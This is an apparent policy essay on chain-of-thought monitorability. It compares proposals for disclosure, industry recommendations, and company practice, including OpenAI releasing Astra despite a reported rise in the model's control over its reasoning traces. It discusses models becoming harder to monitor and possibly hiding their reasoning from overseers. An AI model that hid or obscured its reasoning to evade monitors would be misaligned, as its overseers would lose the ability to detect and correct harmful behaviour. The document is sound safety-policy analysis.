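| What a developer would disclose | Current practice at all three companies |
|---|---|
| Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| How easily a person can follow the traces | Partial |
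| Whether the traces reflect the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial |
| How much a monitor gains from seeing the trace | Full |

Even with full disclosure, the last row can't be compared between companies, because they test different tasks in different ways. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of test open, so that developers can adopt better tests and have less chance to train for a particular score. This makes it harder to hold two companies to the same standard, as an agreement between them would require. Davies and Bearman suggest that evaluators with access inside the companies repeat the comparison.

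Two other proposals would require more of developers. Ryan Greenblatt and others at Redwood Research want companies to publish externally verified figures for opaque serial depth, and to have a public policy on how they would trade performance against monitorability when considering a new architecture. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind want developers to preserve transparent architectures, through commitments or possibly regulation. A company that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not declined.

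Redwood's proposal would require a company to explain how much capability it would give up for readable reasoning, but would let it choose the amount. Shah and Dragan's proposal, applied strictly, would rule out any new architecture that made monitoring worse, however capable it was. That protection is much stronger, but companies would find it harder to accept.

### What companies have recommended

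Researchers from several leading companies helped write the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, but as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. A developer that releases a model whose architecture doesn't produce monitorable traces should explain that decision in the system card.

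The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, takes a similar position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that developers avoid training traces to look nice and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until other tools offer as much insight. It gives one example of giving up capability for readable reasoning, a developer turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible.

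Both documents allow for many exceptions. The Forum qualifies its advice on training and architecture with "all else equal" and says other considerations may override many of its recommendations. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve traces in their present form could hinder better safety methods. For example, scoring a model's reasoning directly might make the model much better behaved but a little harder to monitor, and they think a developer could reasonably accept that. In a later talk, Korbak said that most policies for protecting monitorability involve complicated trade-offs, but he saw no significant downside to measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions.

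These are reasonable grounds for not promising to keep traces readable regardless of the lost capability. But neither document says how much loss a developer should accept, and the Forum's example covers only the easy case, in which a small capability gain does a lot of damage to readability. The Forum's advice is least definite about large gains, where competition would put the most pressure on a company.

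### What companies have done

Companies have followed the advice on measurement fairly well. OpenAI published extensive results for Astra, including unfavourable ones. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its traces were still legible and informative and showed no spontaneous attempts to hide anything.

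It is less clear whether the measurements have changed any decisions. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" and says it takes the decline seriously. It released the model the same day. Astra's control over its traces had increased during reinforcement learning, but the overview does not mention whether the company considered releasing an earlier checkpoint.

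Releasing Astra doesn't clearly break the 2025 recommendations, which only ask developers to weigh monitorability against other factors. Astra was much more capable than its predecessor, and OpenAI argued that it was also better aligned. Still, by reporting a substantial decline in monitorability and releasing the model anyway, OpenAI has shown that it will give up some monitorability for a large enough gain.

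OpenAI uses what it calls significant compute to monitor all of Astra's external use that involves tools, and it monitors the full traces of such models internally. This is separate from the monitorability tax, because monitoring uses whatever the traces contain but doesn't stop future traces from containing less. OpenAI also says the results show the need for ways to examine a model's alignment that don't depend on its trace, which would be useful even if traces stayed readable and essential if they didn't.

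In the statements described here, no company sets a limit on what it would give up to keep reasoning traces readable. A company could set one without promising to protect traces in every case. It might say that it would accept a delay of up to two months, or twice the inference cost for agents with access to sensitive systems, rather than release a model that was substantially harder to monitor. If time horizons doubled every four months, a two-month delay would mean giving up about 29% of the horizon. Outsiders could then check the company's next release against its promise, if it also published the delay and inference cost that the more readable alternative would have required.
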